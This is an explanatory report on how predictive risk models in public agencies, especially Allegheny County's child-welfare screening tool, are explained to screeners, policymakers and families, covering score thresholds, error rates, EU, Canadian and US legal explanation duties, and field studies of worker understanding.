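# Explaining Algorithmic Predictions to Frontline Workers and Policymakers

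## Predictive models in public agencies and the people who use or authorise them

A predictive model is a formula that analysts fit to past records to estimate how likely an event is in a new case. Public agencies use these models where officials must make many similar decisions about people. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) lists uses in sentencing, child welfare, school assignment, job placement and welfare benefits. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) cites Oregon's rules for supervising offenders, which refer to a checklist that estimates whether a person will reoffend within three years of leaving custody or starting probation. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes models that estimate a patient's chance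 of complications after heart surgery.

Most of the people who receive these estimates are experts in fields other than statistics, as are most of the legislators who decide whether an agency may use them. Explaining a model to them is a separate job from building one. Child protection is the best-documented example, largely because one American county published its methods and let researchers watch its staff at work.

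That county is Allegheny, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million residents and includes Pittsburgh. It asked for proposals in 2014 and gave the contract to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. Staff began using the team's Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes it as the first tool of its kind in child welfare. Before then, hotline workers could look up a family's history in the county's linked databases, but they had little time to read it and little guidance on how to weigh it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they were sending investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turning away one in four of the highest-risk ones. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have since adopted similar tools.

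### One call, from the hotline to the decision

Suppose a teacher phones ChildLine, Pennsylvania's 24-hour hotline, because a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school dirty and hungry. State staff sort the report first. According to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022), the county must investigate a report that alleges abuse as state law defines it, but may choose whether to investigate one that alleges neglect. The teacher has described neglect, so the county must decide, and the tool exists to inform that decision. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built it under contract. The county makes 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year, according to its human services director, Erin Dalton, quoted by the National Criminal Justice Association.

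A call screener in the county office checks the details with the teacher, adds the other members of the household, matches their names against the county's data warehouse, and then runs the tool. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe the tool's second version in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. It replaced the first in late 2018 and draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. Each piece of information the model uses is called a factor. Factors include the child's age, the number of reports about the child in the past year, the months a parent has spent in the county jail, and whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy.

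The model uses these factors to estimate the probability of one recorded event, the predicted outcome. In Allegheny, this is a court-ordered removal of the child from home within two years if the county investigates. The first version also had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again. The developers dropped it, partly because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute. Removal is also a proxy, a recorded event used in place of something nobody records directly, in this case serious abuse or neglect.

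The screener sees a risk score from 1 to 20 instead of a probability. Software assigns the scores by ranking the predicted probabilities, so that each score covers five percent of child-referrals (one child on one report). A child who scores 20 is among the five percent with the highest predicted probabilities, but is not necessarily at twice the risk of a child who scores 10. Every child in the household gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest. If the boy scores 12 and the baby 18, the screener sees 18.

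A threshold is a score at which an agency's rule calls for a different action. Under the rules the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in April 2024, 18 is a threshold for households with a child under 16. If such a household scores 18 to 20, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of the number, and the software preselects an investigation. The screener therefore cannot tell from the label whether the score was 18 or 20. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the software preselects no investigation. For all other households, the screener sees the number and no recommendation.

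The screener weighs the label against the allegation and the family's records and makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the county's workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They note that the supervisor may disagree with the screener, the score or both, and may send the report back for more information. To close the teacher's report without an investigation, the supervisor must override the default and document the reason, which supervisors do regularly. If the investigation goes ahead, an investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker ever sees the score. A court decides separately whether to remove a child.

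### What a flag means in numbers

Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the high-risk flag against past referrals that the county had investigated and that the developers had held back from fitting the model. At the time the flag required a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger. Their percentages for the chosen model work out, per 1,000 referrals, to roughly these counts:

| | A child removed within two years | No child removed | Total |
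|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

(The running text of the same document has slightly different percentages, which would move each count by fewer than 20.)

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, here 211 in 1,000, or about 21 percent. Among flagged referrals, the share is about 48 percent. A flagged referral is therefore more than twice as likely as the average referral to end in removal, but removal is still slightly less likely than not, which is hard to guess from the words "high-risk protocol". The 125 flagged referrals with no removal are false positives, and the 98 removals that the flag missed are false negatives. Raising the threshold to 19 would produce fewer false positives and more false negatives, but the formula does not determine which kind of error a county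 should prefer.

Both terms have a second meaning in this field, which causes confusion. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu et al., 2021), a study of a similar tool in Colorado, uses "false positive" for a family that the agency investigates although there was no abuse, and "false negative" for real abuse that the agency screens out. These are errors in a decision, measured against what happened in the home, whereas the counts above are errors in a prediction, measured against what a court later ordered. A neglected child whose family accepts help and stays together counts as a false positive in the table, though few people would call the investigation a mistake. Officials who are given a false positive rate need to know which meaning it uses.

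### Three things to explain

A screener who asks for an explanation of the baby's 18 might want any of three answers.

One kind of explanation describes how the model works in general: which records it uses, which factors carry the most weight, and how often its scores have matched later events. It is the same for every family. Allegheny County publishes most of this information and provides the weights on request.

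Another kind of explanation covers why a particular child got a particular score. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, the fact that the child is an infant raises the score, while a low number of past reports lowers it. The list of factors would look different for the child's older brother, although the formula is the same.

The remaining answer concerns the predicted outcome. The baby's score of 18 reflects the chance that a judge will order her removal, but a screener with a complete and accurate list of the factors behind it could still take them as reasons to expect an injury. This confusion is easy to fall into because Allegheny County's current public page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, which is a broader event than the one the model was built to predict. In their catalogue of the difficulties people have with predictive models,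 Zytek and colleagues list an unclear prediction target separately from distrust of the model and disagreement with its output.

### Why a simple formula does not settle the matter

It is tempting to think that the difficulty lies in complicated models, and that an agency could avoid it by choosing a simple one. The Colorado and Allegheny tools are a good test of this, because they are simple. At their core is a weighted sum:

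*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a factor and each *b* is its weight. A higher sum means a higher predicted risk. Analysts choose the weights with a method called the lasso, which minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to |*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + … + |*b*ₙ|. The penalty makes many weights exactly zero, which removes those factors from the model. In Allegheny, the procedure began with 451 candidate factors and kept 126. In principle, anyone with the list of weights could work out a score by hand.

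The screeners in Colorado were still confused. Zytek and colleagues worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a county whose model was a lasso regression trained on 461 factors. They divided the participants into three teams and gave each team seven to nine real past referrals with scores. One team reported afterwards that it had not known "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it". In later work with screeners who also saw how much each factor had contributed, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues found that most of the confusion and distrust came from the factors. Although people had chosen the factors by hand and worded them in ordinary English, one read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as the family's receipt of food aid, seemed to the screeners irrelevant to the prediction.

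A subtler problem with Allegheny's published list of factors is that some of them overlap. The model counts reports about the child over the past 90, 365 and 548 days, and a separate factor records whether there was ever an earlier report. A report made a month ago changes all four. One of the first things a caseworker would ask is how much an earlier report counts, but no single weight answers that. The answer also changes after 90 days, when the report drops out of the shortest count.

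Vaithianathan and colleagues found that more elaborate models predicted about as well as a simple set of weights, which they noted is easier to install and debug. That simplicity helps the people who develop and maintain the software, but not the screener, who never sees the weights and has to decide about a family.

### Who is deciding what

The people concerned are frontline workers, policymakers and families. How much each kind of explanation matters depends on the decision the person receiving it has to make.

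Frontline workers decide cases quickly. The Colorado teams spent five to ten minutes on each referral, including one or two minutes discussing the decision itself. A worker has to combine the score with what the caller said, and can do so sensibly only if she knows what the score already includes. This varies between tools. Trainers in Douglas County, Colorado, told staff that the score reflected nothing about the current allegations (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*). In Allegheny, however, the second version of the tool added the type of allegation as a factor. A screener there who raises her estimate because the caller alleged neglect may be counting the allegation twice.

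Policymakers decide whether an agency uses a model and under what rules, many of which are not part of the formula. Douglas County's tool predicts the same outcome as Allegheny's on the same scale of 1 to 20, but in Douglas County no score triggers a default, and the team sees the score only after reaching its own decision. Staff debated at length whether investigators should see it too, and decided against it. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with such a tool in a county that also kept the score inside the screening team's meetings. In October 2019, Allegheny officials loosened the low-risk rule, which until then had covered only households where every child was at least 12.

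The reasons behind one baby's score are of little use for decisions of this kind. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (2022) makes a similar distinction between administrators, who can plan staffing from the share of cases that reach a given score, and caseworkers, who may do better with a short list of questions drawn from the important factors. A legislator would probably learn more from the table of errors above than from either. She also has to judge disputes that statistics can't resolve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes one about Allegheny's linked data, which include records of publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. Critics object that using such services is largely a sign of poverty, so including these records draws more scrutiny to poor families. The developers reply that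 the records may be justified because they make the predictions more accurate. Both claims can be true, and deciding which should carry more weight is a political choice.

Affected people, in this example the parents and children, have to decide whether to contest the score or the action that followed from it, though they do not use the score themselves. Some have tried to contest them. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023), revealed that Justice Department attorneys were examining the Allegheny tool for possible discrimination against families with disabilities, and that several people had filed civil rights complaints the previous autumn. Its reporters also obtained the factors used in several agencies' models, some from documents marked confidential. According to Youth Today, the factors included race, poverty rates, disability status and family size, directly or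 by proxy.

A parent who wants to object needs to know that a score existed, which records went into it and whether those records are correct. In Allegheny, the first official she is likely to meet is the investigator who visits her home. The investigator has never seen the score, so cannot give her this information.

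## What the law requires to be explained

In the European Union, a parent might have a legal right to the information that Allegheny's investigator cannot give. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's personal data law, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them and to an account of its likely consequences. The right is certain only for decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects. In Allegheny, the decision to investigate involves a call screener and a supervisor as well as the score, so a European agency with the same procedure could argue that Article 15(1)(h) does not apply.

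That argument weakened in December 2023, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. Software that preselects an investigation at a score of 18 would probably count against the agency.

### What a refused customer was entitled to know

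The leading ruling on what "meaningful information" means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, but the agency pleaded trade secrecy. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it had sent her showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the result the operator had acted on.

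A Vienna court asked an expert what the company should give CK. The expert said she should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also said she should get a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

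The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Merely sending her a complex formula would not meet that standard, nor would a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The company could not use its system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which specialists call a counterfactual explanation.

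The court reasoned that the purpose of the explanation is to help a person use her GDPR right to contest an automated decision, which she cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. By this standard, the list of weights that Allegheny County provides on request would be a poor explanation for a parent, although a researcher auditing the tool would want it.

It is less clear how much detail the standard requires. Under the English text of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release does not bind the court, but its wording fits better with a right to know the procedure, since a bare list of records would not explain to CK why they counted against her.

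Trade secrecy does not override the right. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

### Duties to officials and families under the AI Act

The GDPR right belongs to the person affected by a decision. The EU's 2024 AI Act also creates duties towards the officials who use a system. It separates the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. In Allegheny these would be Vaithianathan's team and the county. The duties below apply to "high-risk" systems, mainly those used in areas listed in the Act's Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential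 services and the administration of justice as examples. Annex III has no separate heading for child protection screening, so a European agency would first have to work out whether its tool falls under one of the others.

*Article 13*, reproduced on the website RGPD, requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also give the agency instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers".

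*Article 14* of the EU AI Act also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a computer's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the ability to decide when not to use the system as another key requirement. For Allegheny's screeners, correct interpretation would include knowing how often a "high-risk protocol" referral ends in removal.

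The agency has its own duties under *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system on them, even if the system only assists an official, which would let a parent know there is a score to contest.

A parent who wants more than notice would turn to *Article 86*. It covers decisions that an agency takes "on the basis of the output" of a system listed in Annex III, with one category excepted, if the decision significantly affects the person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human makes the final decision, whereas human involvement might remove it under the GDPR. The agency must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For a screened-in family, that might mean saying that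 the score set investigation as the default and that the supervisor saw no reason to override it. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that such explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. The Court of Justice found the same purpose in the GDPR, but Article 86 does not mention challenging decisions.

Few of these duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III areas. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes, so a European family could wait nearly four more years for these protections to cover an existing tool.

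Article 86 is outside the chapter that legislators postponed, and under Article 113, which sets the start dates, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027. An agency that received a request for an explanation today could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a court may have to decide whether that reply is valid.

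The same amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. Article 4 of the Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller enterprises. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

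### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has since revised, binds federal departments. It requires them to rate each system's impact on a four-level scale and to explain more when the impact is higher. In the 2019 version, a department with a system at the lowest level could publish a general explanation of common results, for instance on a web page of frequently asked questions. At the two highest levels, it had to send a "meaningful explanation" with every decision that denied someone a benefit or service. At the top level, it also had to provide recurring staff training and have a way to verify that staff had completed it.

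American law has no general equivalent, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required lenders to give a specific reason when they turn down an applicant, including when a model made the decision. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) note in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* that lenders choose these reasons from a standard list of codes, one of which reads "Too many recently opened accounts with balances". An applicant can understand this reason and perhaps act on it, but she does not learn how much the accounts mattered or whether closing one would have changed the result.

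In criminal justice the best-known American rule protects the judge's understanding more than the defendant's. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the court had considered his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, while the company kept its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores but required a written warning in every presentence report that contains one. The warning must tell the judge that:

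- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
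- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These are good reasons for caution, but a judge who has read all five still does not know how many people with a given score go on to reoffend, so she cannot tell whether to discount the score a little or ignore it. In Wisconsin the judge must be told that some information is secret, whereas under the GDPR a court or authority can examine the secret information and decide whether the person scored should see it.

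Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI law in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205. That version required an organisation that used a high-risk system in a decision against someone, for example about a job or a loan, to disclose the principal reasons, how far the system had contributed, what kind of data it had processed and where the data came from. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with review by a human where technically feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and the 2024 terms may differ from the statute now in force.

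### Comprehension and disclosure

The table separates duties of disclosure, which an agency can satisfy by handing over the right information, from duties of comprehension, which concern what the recipient can understand or do afterwards.

| Rule | Who owes it to whom | What it demands | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation to affected person | An intelligible account of how it used her data | Comprehension |
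| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to agency | Comprehensible instructions | Comprehension |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider to overseeing official | A system the official can understand and interpret | Comprehension |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Agency to overseeing official | Competence, training and support | Comprehension |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Agency to affected person | Notice that a system is in use | Disclosure |
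| AI Act, Article 86 | Agency to affected person | A clear and meaningful explanation | Comprehension |
| Canada's directive (2019 version) | Department to affected person | A meaningful explanation, scaled to impact | Comprehension |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender to applicant | A specific reason for refusal | Disclosure |
| *State v. Loomis* | Author of the presentence report to judge | Five written warnings | Disclosure |
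| Colorado's law (2024 version) | Organisation to affected person | Principal reasons, the system's role and data sources | Mostly disclosure |

The word "comprehension" appears often in the last column, but most of those rules set requirements for the document or the system, not for whether the reader understands it. A lawyer can judge instructions "comprehensible" while the screeners who use them remain confused. None of these rules sets a test of understanding, such as asking officials what a score of 18 means and counting the correct answers. No rule in the table requires anyone to give legislators an explanation.

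### Whether a written rule produces usable explanations

Bell and colleagues observed that AI laws tend to state what organisations must make transparent and leave technologists to work out how. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether technologists can do this by giving 194 graduate students a written policy on explanations and a model to explain. The students were taking a course on software engineering and machine learning, and most had already done internships, research or paid work in data science or software. They had also had four hours of lectures and labs on explaining models, and two readings.

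The model was part of a hypothetical low-cost device that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It grades the disease from 0 to 4. Nurses or volunteers would use the device in mobile clinics and patients' homes. Each student spent about eight hours making web pages that explained the device in general, as a handbook might, and individual diagnoses, as a printed handout might.

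In one semester, the researchers randomly divided 124 students into six groups. Some received one sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which calls for plain-language documentation and for clear, timely and accessible explanations. Others also received a list of specific requirements, such as describing the device's limitations, naming the personal data it used, saying how to report harm, and writing for untrained readers at an American eighth-grade level (about age 13). Groups were also told that the policy's purpose was human-AI collaboration or the dignity of individuals, or were given no purpose. The students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades. In another semester, 70 students all received the detailed policy and lost marks if they did not comply.

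When compliance did not affect grades, the policy's wording made little difference. Students reported the model's accuracy whether or not their version of the policy asked for it, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version asked for that. *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), an earlier report on the same 124 students, found that they tended to claim compliance even where they had not complied. Only the detailed policy asked for evidence that the explanation served its purpose, but 58 percent of students with the short policy claimed that their explanation served its purpose, compared with 28 percent of those with the detailed one.

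Grading raised compliance with almost every requirement, but often from a low level. Even when the work was graded, only 20 percent of students reported the personal data behind a diagnosis, and 47 percent gave a way to report misuse or harm. No explanation in either semester complied fully, and only four of the explanations for individual patients met the reading level. The reading measure is a little harsh, because its formula counts the syllables in each word, and "diabetic retinopathy" has nine.

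The researchers also judged whether the intended readers could use the explanations, regardless of compliance. They found four kinds of failure:

- **The reader would need to know machine learning.** This applied to 88 percent of the explanations. Students wrote about "kappa" and "confusion matrix" where a nurse would expect to read how often the device misses the disease. Nearly half of the explanations for patients included a picture of the eye with highlighted areas and no account of what the highlighting meant.
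- **The explanation ignored the setting.** In 66 percent of cases, students described the model and forgot the clinic. Some reported its accuracy for different groups of patients without telling nurses which groups needed extra care. Few told patients what to do next.
- **The patient would need to know medicine.** About 22 percent of the explanations for patients used terms such as "neovascularization" without explaining them.
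- **Not even an expert could interpret it.** This was true of 7 percent of explanations for patients and 12 percent of those for nurses. One student printed a list of numbers showing how much each pixel in the top row of the photograph had affected the result.

Stricter enforcement did little to fix most of these problems. The share of patient explanations that required knowledge of machine learning was 88 percent without grading and 86 percent with it. The only statistically significant improvement was in attention to the setting, mainly in the handbooks for nurses. Even with grading, about a quarter of the handbooks and nearly four in five of the patient handouts ignored the setting. Nahar and colleagues think the handbooks improved because, to meet the requirements on harms and reporting, students had to think about how people would use the device.

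Enforcement may not explain all of that improvement, because the researchers compared different classes in different semesters and told only the graded class that its readers would be nurses and patients. Students in the graded class were no better at naming the responsible organisation, the one requirement that the researchers did not grade, which supports enforcement as the cause of the rise in compliance. But knowing who the readers were could have contributed to the students' attention to the setting.

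Another reason for caution is that the researchers judged the explanations themselves, without testing them on nurses or patients. Company developers would also probably know more about health care than these students did, and could ask a clinician. But the students had recently studied explanation methods, which many working developers have not.

Some students produced good explanations with the same training and time. One told the patient the diagnosis, described what was happening in the eye and what it could lead to, and ended with "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." Others saw the writing as a distraction from engineering, and one objected that software experts do not usually need "perfect English and documentation skills".

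An agency that buys a model and writes "clear and accessible explanations" into the contract should expect explanations that the model's developers find clear. It would probably do better to name the readers and ask for specific content, such as the kinds of cases where the model is least reliable and whom to call when a score looks wrong. Nahar and colleagues also recommend that rules suggest methods, including user interviews and controlled experiments on the explanations. Their students often complained that writing in plain language was difficult, but did not acknowledge how hard it was to know what a nurse or a patient would want explained.

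## Finding out what frontline workers need to know

Developers can ask nurses or caseworkers what they need explained, but people who use a model every day are not always right about how they use it. One call screener in Allegheny County told researchers that the risk score had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers watched the same screener switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener said, although the score was too low to trigger the county's default.

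### Watching, interviewing and rehearsing

Observation can reveal what an interview alone would miss. A researcher sits beside the worker, follows real cases and asks her to think aloud, noting when she looks at the score, what she checks next and whom she consults. This is slow because most of the job does not involve the model. Kawakami and colleagues watched Allegheny's screeners take 32 calls, and only seven led to a recommendation using the tool.

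Interviews are better at revealing what a worker believes about the model, which past cases she remembers and what pressure she feels from managers. But they depend on her memory and her willingness to criticise her employer. Kawakami and colleagues left even the participants' code numbers off a few sensitive quotations so that nobody in the office could work out who had spoken.

In a simulated case review, several people assess the same past referrals, so differences between their answers cannot come from differences between the cases. Researchers can also change what is on the screen without affecting a family. The Colorado team that had not known what the score meant was taking part in such a review. The drawback is that nothing is at stake, because no child is in danger and no manager is counting how often the team disagrees with the tool.

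Researchers can also let participants ask the questions. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people without technical training to decide whether an institution should adopt either an employment prediction system or a health wristband for older people. Participants had two 15-minute periods to ask a researcher anything they liked, the second with a list of sample questions, and the researcher answered aloud. Those who thought the system was risky wanted to know why anyone would introduce it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. The answers made participants more confident, but they had trouble judging how much they had understood. Recording what people ask is a good start, but it will miss what they don't know to ask about. These participants were also people whom such systems might affect, and a caseworker would probably ask different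 questions.

### What an explanation is for

The answers are easier to use if the agency first settles which decision the explanation should help with. Explanations of a predictive model have five main uses in public agencies, each with its own user and goal.

| Use | User | What the explanation should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in the model | Analysts who build it | Spotting a factor that should not matter, such as a record that staff complete only after the predicted event |
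| Deciding whether to adopt it | Senior officials and regulators | Judging whether the model's general behaviour makes sense |
| Deciding whether to act on a score | Frontline workers | Recognising cases where the score is wrong |
| Deciding what action to take | Frontline workers | Choosing among the kinds of help available |
| Contesting or changing a result | The person scored | Finding errors in the data, and learning what she could do differently |

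Allegheny's screeners need help only with deciding whether an investigator should visit a family. Other people decide later which services the family gets. A teacher with a list of students at risk of not graduating has to decide what to do about each one, so she needs to know whether the problem is a hard course, bullying or transportation. The factors behind the prediction may hint at the cause, but a factor can predict an outcome without causing it.

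The people who build models see some of these differences first-hand. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) report interviews from late 2016 with 27 people, mostly modellers and project managers, who worked on predictive models for public bodies in five countries outside the United States. Several said that managers accepted a model more readily if they could follow its logic, and some tax agencies had passed over more complex methods for that reason. One police modeller had trouble explaining how well a model predicted car accidents. Very few of the 40 million records in the data were crashes, so the model was right nearly all the time and senior managers thought it was close to perfect, but only 20 percent of the accidents it predicted happened. Managers did understand "a 1/5 chance of an accident here tomorrow". These interviews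 are good evidence of what builders have to explain to their superiors, but they describe what frontline workers need only second-hand.

There is little evidence that explanations achieve any of the five goals in practice. A convincing test would need a real task, the people who normally do it, real data, and a comparison that separates the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. As of the early 2020s, no published study appears to have met all four conditions. In one test, anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen during surgery better when they saw a prediction with reasons than when they saw only the patient's data. But none of them saw the prediction without the reasons, so the prediction alone might account for the improvement. A test with professional fraud analysts did include that comparison, but half of the transactions it used were fraudulent, when the true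 share was about 15 percent, and analysts who expect fraud that often may interpret explanations differently.

### Allegheny's workers after five years

Kawakami and colleagues visited Allegheny's intake office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The county had been using the tool for about five years, and eight of the thirteen workers had been in their jobs at least that long. The workers had little time to consider a score. The two supervisors the researchers observed made 14 decisions in an hour and a half.

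Most of the workers knew very little about how the tool worked. They remembered some training, years earlier, on how to run it and view the score, but few recalled anyone telling them which factors it used or how much each one counted, and one screener asked the interviewer about them. The software itself displayed only a number or a label.

Screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. They read through a family's history and guessed what the score would be. Although the procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to each report, colleagues in the open-plan office discussed scores that made no sense to them. Some also tested the tool by leaving a relative out of the calculation, noting the score, then adding the relative and running it again. They could only test small changes, because the tool reads the saved referral and larger ones would have made the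 official record inaccurate.

Their guesses about scores were often accurate, but their theories about the model were only partly right:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | They did |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | It had counted since 2018, in broad categories |
| Contact with public services raises the score | Juvenile probation and substance abuse records raised it, records of neurotic disorders slightly lowered it, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
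| More people on the report means a higher score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Younger victims get higher scores | They generally did |

The belief about the number of people may be less wrong than it looks. If nothing else changes, an extra child lowers the weighted sum for each child. But the extra child also has a score, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household, so the displayed number can rise despite the negative weight. Giving the screener the list of weights would correct her understanding of the model but make her worse at predicting the number she will see.

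The mistake about allegations could affect decisions more. Supervisors said the allegation was their main reason for overriding a high score. Those who think the model ignores the type of allegation are the most likely to double-count it. One screener told the researchers that allegations made no difference, then added caregiver substance abuse and neglect to an existing case and saw the score go up.

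Other surprises had no visible cause. One supervisor ran the same referral several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7, although nothing seemed to have changed. Kawakami and colleagues did not establish why. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives two possible reasons for odd scores: the underlying records change, and the software can miss records filed under a second identity for the same person. A worker who does not know this may conclude that the tool is unreliable, as several did, including one who compared using it to "religious faith".

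Workers had good reasons to disagree with some scores. In one case, the calculation included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the office overrode the result. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the score did not account for. Screeners also recognised feuding parents who kept reporting each other, which pushes the score up whether or not the child is in danger. To make such corrections well, a screener needs to know what the model has already counted. For example, before discounting the father's record, she needs to know whether the score included it.

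Some workers found the score useful when they were undecided or in a hurry. One said it helped with reports of a dirty house, where she might be judging a family by her own cultural standards. Middle scores, from about 10 to 14, were the hardest to use, and workers generally disregarded them. The county's rules are least likely to supply a default in these cases, so a worker might have hoped for the most help there.

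Explaining the scores would not have resolved all of the workers' concerns. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often the office overrode the high-risk default, and some workers believed there was an unspoken limit on overrides. They sometimes agreed with a score against their own judgement to avoid being accused of "not using the tool". Caseworkers then complained about having to investigate, and the supervisor could not easily explain why they had to, because caseworkers never see the score. Several workers wanted help justifying decisions to the people affected, as well as reasons for the score.

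We can't tell from thirteen people in one office how common these problems are, and the researchers did not test whether better-informed workers made better decisions. But the confusion also appears outside Allegheny. For *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*, Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 people in two county agencies where staff make screening decisions in teams, then checked their findings in focus groups with 39 people. Supervisors in particular valued the score as extra information, but practitioners said that limited understanding of the score made it less useful and that it did not always match the content of the referral.

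### How much to tell them

Allegheny's workers knew so little because the county had chosen not to tell them more. According to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers who understood the model would manipulate its inputs to get the score they wanted. Yet the public had access to more information than the staff had been given. The county states in its frequently asked questions that race is not a factor, though some factors correlate with it, while several workers were still guessing about this. Vaithianathan and colleagues also published the list of factors.

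The fear of manipulation is reasonable. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) documents manipulation at an agency in Wisconsin, where the researchers observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff over two years. Caseworkers there complete a 104-item assessment of each foster child's needs and strengths, known as CANS. An algorithm uses their answers to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster care and calculate what the state pays the foster parents. Caseworkers exaggerated children's needs to raise the payment, partly because the basic rate was low and they were afraid of losing good foster homes. Some foster parents also pressed them to match the payment for a previous child. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to exaggerate needs without raising suspicion, and the data stopped reflecting what the children needed.

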